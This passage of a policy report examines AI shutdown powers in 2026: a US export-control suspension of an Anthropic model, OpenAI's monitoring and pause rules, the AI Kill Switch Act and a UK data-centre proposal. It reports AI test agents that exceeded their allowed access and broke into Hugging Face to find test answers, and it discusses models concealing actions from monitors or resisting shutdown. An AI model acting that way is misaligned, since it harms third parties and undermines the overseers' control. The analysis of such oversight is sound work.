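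Whether a total stop was proportionate depends largely on what attackers could do without Fable 5. In the earlier illustration, a stop that does 10 units of harm and prevents 100 is worthwhile when the chance of a real threat is above 10%. If the same attackers could do 90% of the damage with other models, withdrawing Fable 5 would prevent only 10 units, and the stop would break even only if the threat were certain. If the bypass had opened up abilities that only Mythos had, the threshold would be closer to 10%. The disputed question of whether rival models could do the same things therefore mattered more to the decision than how likely an attack was.

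Many of the people who lost access use such models to find and repair security weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter, organised by Stamos, asking the government to reverse the order. They feared that developers would remove useful defensive abilities from their models to avoid the same treatment. CEPA (2026), a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, argued that the order hampered defenders without deterring attackers, who could turn to Chinese models with fewer safeguards. These are informed predictions, but neither the signatories nor CEPA measured how many repairs were delayed because Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days.

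Allied governments also lost access. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned of "a nation that can be unplugged overnight". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that a presidential memorandum issued a week before the order said no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American national security staff depend. The order made a company do much the same to US allies. Buyers of American chips had feared being cut off through a switch in the hardware, and the order showed that a foreign government can lose an AI service without one.

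### The case for acting first

Export controls exist to prevent transfers that nobody can reverse. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless (2026) finds the government's case persuasive on those grounds: officials stop the export first and judge the technical merits later. If a foreign intelligence service had used the model to find weaknesses in a power grid, the service would still have known about them after the model was withdrawn a month later, but officials can lift a suspension as soon as the facts are clear.

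The warning was also credible. If the reports are right, it came from Amazon, which has a large financial stake in Anthropic's success and engineers able to test the claims, although it also competes with Anthropic in AI. Other companies called too. Anthropic itself had said that Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public. An official who ignored all this would have had difficulty explaining the delay if an attack had followed.

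That argument justifies a short stop better than a long one, because the case for acting before the facts are known weakens once people have had time to establish them. Anthropic says its staff were working with the government on the evidence throughout. The order had no expiry date, so Commerce never had to show later that the danger still justified keeping hundreds of millions of people from using the model.

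### The quarrel behind the order

Anthropic was already in court against the administration. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never given an American firm. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon was right to throw Anthropic out. An administration source dismissed Moussouris, the outside reviewer, as a "radical Democrat".

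Sacks denied any connection between the order and these disputes, and some evidence supports him. Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure, as OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a short list of government-approved partners. However, OpenAI received a request before its release, whereas Anthropic received a legal order three days after its own.

On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, struck down the Pentagon's designation and found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her ruling does not establish why Commerce acted, because it concerned a different department and a different power, but it is a reason to have someone outside the administration check such orders. With no published standard and no independent finding, even an official acting in good faith had no way to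 prove that the quarrel had not influenced the order.

### Amodei's proposal and other safeguards

On 10 June, two days before the order, Amodei had called for a government power of this kind in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they fly. Under his proposal, models trained with more than a set amount of compute would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects.

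If that assessment showed unacceptable risks, the government could "block or deter deployment". Amodei wanted the power limited to the four risks and protected against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He wanted regulators to be able to reverse a release as well as prevent one.

The June order concerned cyberattacks, which are on Amodei's list of risks, but it lacked the independent assessment and the protections. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed the order on Amodei's own "fear mongering". Amodei does not say in his outline what the government may do when a credible warning arrives after release and a proper assessment would take weeks.

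The Atlantic Council's proposals deal more directly with emergencies. CAISI would assess the danger, and BIS could restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. The finding would go to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the company could appeal. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted 19 days. The written finding would have made more difference, because Anthropic could have challenged it within days.

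The Atlantic Council would require the finding to show "broad, ongoing harm". Taken literally, that would bar the government from acting until an attack was under way, when the main advantage of a swift order is that it can prevent one. A lower standard for a stop of a few days, and a higher one for extending it, would keep that advantage and still force an early review.

To regain access in June, Anthropic had to go through the department that had ordered the shutdown. It repaired a flaw and also made promises about models it had not yet released: earlier government access for testing, staff to work alongside the testers, and a share of its computing power. Some of these promises may well improve safety, and Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. But an authority that can keep a profitable service offline while it negotiates can obtain concessions that have little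 to do with the original threat.

The order also changed the bargaining position of companies that had received no letter. The executive order of 2 June had made pre-release review voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. Kessler told the House hearing that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers who skipped that review, and that the industry now knew this. That month, members of Congress introduced a bill that would give the government an explicit shutdown power.

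## AI companies that hold their own off-switch

The Commerce Department decided to stop Fable 5 but needed Anthropic to carry out the decision. Most decisions about whether to stop a model never involve a government. The company running the model can see what it is doing, keeps the logs, employs people who understand them, and can end a session within minutes. An outside authority has to ask the company for this information, expertise, and action. In practice, then, the company holds the off-switch. Its stops usually act on software and leave the chips switched on.

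### What OpenAI noticed, and when

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It intended the agents to work alone and without open internet access, but they exchanged messages, got online, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it.

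| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call staff to the test; they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After the agents cause an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and begins repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
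| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, but OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents misbehaving about seven weeks earlier. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only when the two companies compared evidence. It had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

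The decision of 27 June is the most revealing, because the alert was correct and staff traced it to the right test, but they saw no need to stop the test. When a second team dealt with the outage in July, its leaders did not understand why the agents' messages, which colleagues had seen in May, mattered. OpenAI had the information and the means to act, but the people who could have made the connection did not have all the information.

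Finding everything that needed stopping also took time. OpenAI reported that all work involving the main model's family had been shut down by 23 July, then found another version, which was little used, still running and stopped it on 29 July.

### The 30-minute rule

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI set out a new procedure in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Automated detectors monitor a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

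The new rule reverses the burden of proof by requiring staff to show that it is safe to continue. In June, they asked whether the evidence required a stop. The June responders could not have shown that continuing was safe, because they had confirmed that the suspicious activity was real. If the system had ranked their alert as severe enough, the rule would have called for a pause two weeks before the break-in.

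OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made that assessment knowing what had happened. The monitoring also has to be running on the work that needs it. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests.

For now the rule is an instruction to staff, who could hesitate or sleep through the alert. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test if nobody responds, and its final goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. It told two members of Congress much the same, Reuters reported in *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). In November it announced Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page describes as a way to "track and stop AI workloads".

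An automatic stop removes the delay, but it gives nobody the chance to recognise a false alarm first. That is a reasonable trade-off for a single test, because staff can restart it. Gruetzemacher objected to automatic triggers for far more severe measures, such as cutting off a country's electricity.

OpenAI has since proposed applying the same burden of proof before any alarm sounds. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI says it is still building towards a full safety case of the kind used in aviation.

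### What frequent alarms cost

Suppose the monitor sends 100 severe alerts, of which five are real. In half an hour staff can clear 80 of the 95 false alarms and confirm two of the five real threats. That leaves 18 alerts unresolved, three of them real. (These figures are illustrative.)

| Rule | Pauses | Needless pauses | Real threats left running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop only if staff can prove danger | 2 | 0 | 3 |
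| Continue only if staff can prove a false alarm | 20 | 15 | 0 |

The second rule catches three more threats but causes 15 needless pauses. It is worth having if a missed threat does more than five times as much harm as a needless pause. A break-in at another company would easily exceed that threshold, but a model cheating on a programming exercise might not, so there is good reason to limit the rule to the most severe alerts.

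OpenAI's early experience suggests that such alerts could be rare. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the company's monitor for internal coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest level in five months, out of tens of millions of sessions. That is six or seven alerts a day, many of them from deliberate tests. Staff could review that many, but pausing work for each would be disruptive. The figures date from March, before OpenAI extended its monitoring to more kinds of work and more capable models, so they are a poor guide to the present rate.

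Monitoring takes a lot of computing even when it raises no alarm. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not say how much of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders cannot work out how much computing monitoring adds overall.

Longer pauses are far more disruptive. After the incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Staff who know how much disruption a pause causes have a reason to declare an alarm false, and one of the three teams that judge alarms is the research team, whose own work is at stake. The requirement for conclusive evidence gives some protection against this. In August OpenAI was still clarifying who could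 order a stop and who could approve a restart. An internal group of safety leaders and a committee of its foundation's board oversee the changes, so the review also happens inside the organisation.

### Calls for a switch in the hardware

OpenAI's procedure stops jobs running on its machines and does not rely on an off-switch in the chips. Its head of hardware, Richard Ho, has argued for going further. *OpenAI hardware chief calls for kill switches to counter devious AI models* (Gülen, 2025) reports that he told a conference in Santa Clara in September 2025 that future AI infrastructure needed hardware safety features, including kill switches. "These things are devious, the models are really devious," he said. He was concerned that software safeguards are built on the assumption that someone can always turn the system off.

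On 19 July, AI agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI was still able to stop the tests, but an AI system with that much control over its machines might be able to interfere with a software stop command. A hardware switch would be harder for it to interfere with.

Ho called for such switches in a speech, but OpenAI's August plans contain only software tools and security measures. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so they would probably need a chip designer or cloud company to build the switch. That company might then be able to use it too.

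### Anthropic's delay without an incident

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first major stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

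The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research into stronger ones.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that the model behind this estimate probably underestimates the effect slightly.

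Both descriptions can be true. Anthropic may lose much of its lead in six weeks, but its other research continues in the meantime, so the next advances arrive almost as soon. The group estimates that the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These are forecasts from a model, so the comparison between the two measures is probably more useful than the exact number of days.

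The delay may still make the next model safer if the security and alignment work succeeds, but it gives everyone else little extra time to prepare.

### Who pays when a company stops

A company that stops loses revenue and research time, while its rivals can keep going. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned of "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field.

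The earlier threshold of 10%, for a stop that costs 10 units and prevents 100 units of harm, assumed that whoever decides counts all the harm. Suppose the company bears the whole cost of stopping but only 20 of the 100 units of harm, because the rest would fall on other people. Stopping is then worthwhile for the company only if the chance of harm is above 50%. If stopping would also lose it 5 units of business to a rival, the threshold rises to 75%, even though the rival's gain may offset that loss for society. People who sincerely care about safety could still feel this pressure when making the decision.

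Companies do sometimes stop at their own expense. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July incident forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Most of the direct damage was to another company, although OpenAI's reputation was also at risk.

Caution can also bring commercial benefits. Amodei argues that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit, which pushes competitors to copy them. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do the company much harm. They might react differently to a year-long delay.

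### The stops outsiders cannot see

The public learned about the 27 June decision because the tests later led to a break-in and OpenAI published what its staff had advised. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, there might never have been a public report. When a company declines to stop and no incident follows, outsiders have no record of the decision to examine.

Even after the break-in, outsiders saw only part of the evidence. Representative Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, complained that OpenAI had refused to release the logs. Two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated for OpenAI, but Casar wrote that they had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May. They still showed that the incident was much bigger than OpenAI's first disclosures suggested, with some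 700 agents taking part in the attack.

OpenAI has since adopted a voluntary framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published six reports with it in September. This is an improvement, but the company still chooses what to investigate and publish.

It can also be hard to tell whether an announced stop is real. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, one reader asked whether Anthropic might just have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers on to the next stage of work. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

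Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees. They could check whether a pause was real, and might also see an alarm that the company had decided to ignore. This partly addresses the problem of secrecy, but access alone would not let evaluators overrule the company.

Amodei wants the government to have that power. He had already proposed letting it block a model's release, and his November outline for legislation would also let it block training and internal use. Lifland expects contested judgements and "many huge problems", because the science of assessing these risks is still immature, but prefers government control to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

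## The AI Kill Switch Act in the United States

The Commerce Department used a law written for exports when it stopped Anthropic's models in June. Six weeks later, on 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill written specifically for AI shutdowns, H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). It would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

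The company that operates the model would receive the order under the bill, and could usually comply in software. The bill doesn't require a switch in any chip. Its closest measure to hardware intervention, reducing the compute available to a model, is optional.

### Who gives the order and who must obey

The Secretary would act "through the Director", meaning the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), since the bill amends the part of the Homeland Security Act that governs CISA. The agency helps defend federal networks and critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Before ordering anything, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

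Neither of them could veto the order. All three officials also answer to the same president, so they lack the independence that makes several signatures safer than one. The bill does not require a finding from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre.

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, or a product containing one, and offers it to others, if the company and its affiliates together earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

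The revenue test could leave out the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. If the $500 million has to come from that model, Anthropic would not have met the test through Fable 5, however dangerous it was. Anthropic would qualify if an earlier model had earned enough, or if the test counted revenue from all its models together, but the text is unclear on how to count revenue. A laboratory with a very capable model and no customers would not be covered at all. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece, calls revenue and computing power a poor proxy for how dangerous a rogue agent is.

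The Secretary could correct this, because the bill requires new definitions of the covered companies and systems within 90 days and every year after that. But the same provision lets the Secretary, who holds the shutdown power, decide who is subject to it.

Under any definition, the bill would not cover some copies of a model. A company that publishes its model's weights can close its own service but cannot stop the copies that other people run. Lieu referred to "advanced closed-weight models" when he urged Congress to act (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The Secretary also could not use the bill against a thief running a stolen copy, or order a data centre to cut the power if its owner only rented out the machines.

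### The trigger conditions

The Secretary may issue an order after a "covered incident", which means any of the following:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
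- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill's examples of loss of control include a system that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its own safety restrictions without permission, or gains access to its own weights. None of the four conditions applies during red-teaming, which the bill defines as adversarial testing in a controlled environment, or during "other structured testing".

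Only the condition about deaths and damage requires anyone to have suffered harm. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes a loss-of-control scenario as a risky action that the developer did not intend, but the Act's definition does not require the action to be risky. If a customer's coding agent skips a test that keeps failing and leaves this out of its log, it has concealed an action from a monitor, which is a covered incident on a literal reading.

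The company would then have 15 days to report the incident to the Secretary. If one in ten moderate alerts from OpenAI's monitor for coding agents had counted as a covered incident, OpenAI would have filed a report every day and a half, and CISA would have had to find the serious cases among them.

Broad conditions also make the power easier to misuse. An order must be proportionate, so the Secretary could not lawfully shut down a model because its developer skipped a test. But if nearly every large developer has a covered incident on file, officials can choose which company to pursue, and a company that suspects a political motive would have trouble proving it.

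### An incident that "has occurred" and a "credible risk"

Before issuing an emergency order, the Secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred", so a likely incident isn't enough. The bill doesn't state how certain the Secretary must be or require a written technical assessment.

A different standard appears in the part of the bill about the rules for companies. There the Secretary must consider requiring them to have technical abilities based on a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which would apply when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of a covered incident. The possible measures include:

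- slowing the rate at which a model answers, limiting users' access to it, or reducing its compute
- disabling a particular capability
- suspending the model or shutting it down
- moving a service that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version

The bill contains a version of the proportionate response that Ma and Forzani want, but the Secretary only has to consider it. Even if the Secretary adopted it, the text requires companies to have the ability to respond this way and does not say who decides when to use it. A company might need the ability to throttle its model at the first credible warning but have no duty to use it, and the emergency power would not yet let the Secretary order the company to throttle the model.

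Whether the Secretary could act on a threat seen in advance depends on where the threat comes from. If a model in commercial use hides an ability from its monitor, a covered incident has already occurred, and the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt. Planned misuse by people may not count as a covered incident, because a model that follows a criminal's instructions may not conceal anything or resist shutdown.

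| Situation | Could the Secretary issue an emergency order? |
|---|---|
| A model in commercial use hides an ability from its monitor | Yes, even if no harm has followed |
| A model interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction | Yes, even if no harm has followed |
| Tests show that a model could help design a pathogen, but nobody has used it that way | No |
| Intelligence agencies learn that a group plans an attack with a model's help | Probably not |
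| A user finds a way round a model's safeguards and has caused no damage | Probably not |

If the incident involves a pathogen, waiting until it has occurred could mean waiting for ten deaths. By then, people might already have the design and no longer need the model. The Secretary could still call the company and ask it to stop, as officials did in June, but the company could refuse without breaking this law.

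Some of the bill's supporters seem to think it covers such cases. In the press release *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for empowering the government to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The emergency power in the bill's text is narrower than Carson's description suggests.

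### What an order could require

Every covered company would have to be able to stop its model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. An order could require any of these measures, and probably milder ones too, since the list is not exhaustive. The sponsors' press release also lists throttling among the capabilities companies must have. The bill itself includes throttling only among the measures the Secretary must consider, so an official might order a slowdown that the company has not built the means to carry out.

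The order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. That wording covers the danger but omits the harm from stopping the system, which is also part of the expected-loss calculation. The Secretary must consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules for companies, but the bill does not repeat this duty for emergency orders. If a hospital network and a power company both relied on a model, the Secretary could consider the effects on them before issuing an emergency order, but would not clearly have to.

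In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) describes the bill as "graduated by design", with a shutdown only as a last resort. Proportionality favors leaving shutdown until last, but the Secretary does not have to try a milder measure first or explain why it would fail.

After receiving an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the technical records of its activity), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other forensic work. The preserved weights and records give investigators evidence and allow the model to be restarted later.

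The bill does not specify when that restart may happen. It sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one. Anthropic recovered Fable 5 by negotiating with the department that had stopped it, and a company under this bill could have to do the same.

### Petition, court and fines

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and the petition is treated as denied if no answer comes. This prevents the government from blocking an appeal by ignoring the petition, but it lets the Secretary reject one without giving a reason. The Secretary who issued the order also reconsiders it, acting through the same Director.

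The first outside review would come from the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit). A company has 60 days from the order to file there, and the bill does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. It also leaves in place the court's ordinary power to suspend an order while it considers a case. A suspension might matter more than the final ruling to a company losing customers every day.

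If the June order had followed this timetable, Anthropic would have had until 14 June to petition, and the Secretary would have answered, or refused by not answering, by 19 June. The company could have gone to court at any time up to 11 August. Commerce lifted its controls on 30 June, so the Secretary's answer would have come in time to be useful, but a full court decision might not have. Even so, this is more protection than Anthropic had under export law.

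The bill allows only the company that receives the order to seek review. A customer whose business depends on the model gets a notice but cannot appeal.

Congress would also receive a report on the incident, including the Secretary's determination, the actions ordered and the company's name. The bill sets no deadline for this report. The public might learn less, because non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

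After notice and a chance for a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the general requirements and up to $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, $20 million is about two weeks of revenue from its model. A company that earned $36.5 billion a year from its models would take in $100 million a day, so it might find paying the fine cheaper than complying. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company would find it harder to treat a court order as a business expense.

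An exemption for technical defects could weaken the duty to maintain a working switch. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If such a defect made a company's shutdown mechanism fail in an emergency, the company could repair it three weeks later and owe no penalty. The bill does not explicitly require companies to test the mechanism regularly, although the Secretary's rules might. The Secretary would have 90 days to issue those binding rules, and CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting models down.

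### Would the bill have reached the OpenAI incident?

The sponsors' press release presents the bill as a response to both the break-in at Hugging Face and the June order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role. But the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI itself connected its agents to the break-in, which may explain why the bill fits the incident so poorly.

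The main obstacle is the exclusion for testing, since the agents were taking a hacking test when they broke out. CyberScoop's opinion piece argues that the bill therefore leaves out the kind of incident that prompted it. The sponsors could reply that red-teaming has to take place in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's systems were not part of the test. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define, and OpenAI's test was still running. A clause ending the exclusion once a system leaves its test environment would settle the matter.

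Another difficulty is that the model was unreleased. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others. But the text applies that condition to the company and defines the system only by the cost of its computing power. OpenAI might therefore qualify because of the products it sells, and then be responsible for its unreleased models too.

The definition of loss of control refers to an unintended goal, but Lieu wrote that the model was "just trying to finish its homework". If so, it was pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it, and only its methods were unintended. However, the examples in the text, such as evading safety restrictions, suggest that the drafters also meant to include bad methods.

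Even if the bill had applied, its 15-day reporting deadline might have made it useless. OpenAI's staff traced a security alert to the test on 27 June, so a report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the break-in. If the 15 days had started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, the report would have been due on 4 August, after the company had stopped the models itself. A report on what one team saw in late May would have reached CISA about a month before the break-in, but only if that team had recognised an incident that colleagues later failed to recognise with more evidence.

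### Would it have authorised the June order?

The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not have applied to Commerce's action. The department acted because a person could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and because foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. Nobody had reported ten deaths or $100 million in damage, or alleged that the models had hidden anything from a monitor or resisted a shutdown.

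The government's best argument would have been that a model answering a forbidden request disobeys its developer's instructions in a high-stakes setting, one of the text's examples of loss of control. But that example must also involve a goal the developer or operator did not intend, and most people would describe a successful jailbreak as misuse by a person. If jailbreaks did count as loss of control, the Secretary could act against almost any frontier model, because someone usually finds a way around some of its safeguards.

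The bill would not have prevented the June order either. It does not repeal Commerce's powers or make the new procedure the only route to a shutdown. An official who could not show that an incident had occurred could still ask Commerce for another private letter, which would carry fewer rights of appeal. To replace what Lieu calls "a blunt trade instrument", Congress would also have to restrict its use.

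### The case for the bill

Lieu's strongest argument is that the government should write its emergency procedure before an emergency. In June, the government had no published thresholds and no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". H.R. 9917 at least identifies the official, lists the conditions and provides a route to court. No federal law currently requires AI companies to be able to stop their own models, and the press release cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. That result shows support for being able to shut a model down, but not necessarily for letting a cabinet secretary order it.

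He also compares the bill to product recalls, in which regulators remove contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars from the market. The comparison is good, but it supports a stronger power than the bill contains. A car regulator can demand a recall because faulty brakes are likely to kill someone, whereas under H.R. 9917 a dangerous flaw in a model would not by itself justify an emergency order.

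### Backdoors and the "internet kill switch"

CyberScoop's opinion piece compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, which Nvidia also cited when it objected to switches in hardware. The piece calls a mandatory kill switch a backdoor into systems that banks, power grids and water companies increasingly rely on. The objection is less convincing for a hosted model than for a chip. The bill gives the government no key and no direct access, and a company that runs a model on its own or rented servers can already turn it off, as Anthropic did within hours in June. Building a new remote control to comply would add some risk, but much of what the bill requires exists today.

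The same piece's objection to CISA's discretion is more persuasive, as is its warning that foreign customers may avoid American agents that Washington can stop. The June order had already given those customers a reason to do so, though, and a law with published conditions might worry them less than a power with none. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that the current proposals leave it dangerously unclear who orders a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. H.R. 9917 is clear about who can order one but much less clear about when.

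Congress had a similar argument in 2010, when Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper proposed letting the president declare a national cyber emergency. An office in the Department of Homeland Security could then direct the owners of critical infrastructure to take protective measures. Opponents called this an "internet kill switch". The sponsors denied that they wanted to shut down the internet, and after Egypt's government cut off the country's internet access in January 2011, they introduced a version that expressly ruled out a shutdown. Neither version became law.

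The 2010 proposal and H.R. 9917 both give the executive branch emergency power over privately owned systems, to be exercised by the Department of Homeland Security. A model is a narrower target than the internet, since customers can often switch to a competitor. But the older bill addressed two problems that H.R. 9917 leaves open: it applied to imminent attacks as well as actual ones, and its emergency measures lapsed after 30 days unless officials renewed them.

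### Where the bill stands in December 2026

H.R. 9917 has not become law, and at the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. Otherwise the bill expires, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A separate attempt in the Senate has already failed. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a bill requiring companies to build an emergency shutdown button into superintelligent models, and on 16 September he asked the Senate to approve it by unanimous consent. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, and a single objection blocks such a request (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Paul argued that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the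 technology (Anadolu Agency, *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*).

*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that senators of both parties had not expected any AI bill to advance that week. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

H.R. 9917 is unlikely to pass this year because so little time is left, but its prospects in the House should improve in January, when Democrats will control the chamber and Lieu will be caucus chair, the party's fourth-ranking House post. He also plans to publish a wider bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of December, according to *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026). Lieu wants Congress to set broad standards and leave the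 details to government agencies, because specific requirements in law may need revising as the technology changes. For a shutdown power, those details would include how much evidence an official needs before using it.

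## Proposed British powers to shut down data centres

A British proposal would let a government minister close a whole data centre, whereas the American bill leaves the shutdown to the AI company. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, put it forward in the spring of 2026 as new clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the country's rules on protecting essential services from cyberattack. He worked on it with a campaign group, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, and eleven other MPs from several parties signed it. Sobel told The Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts".

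### What the minister would have to believe

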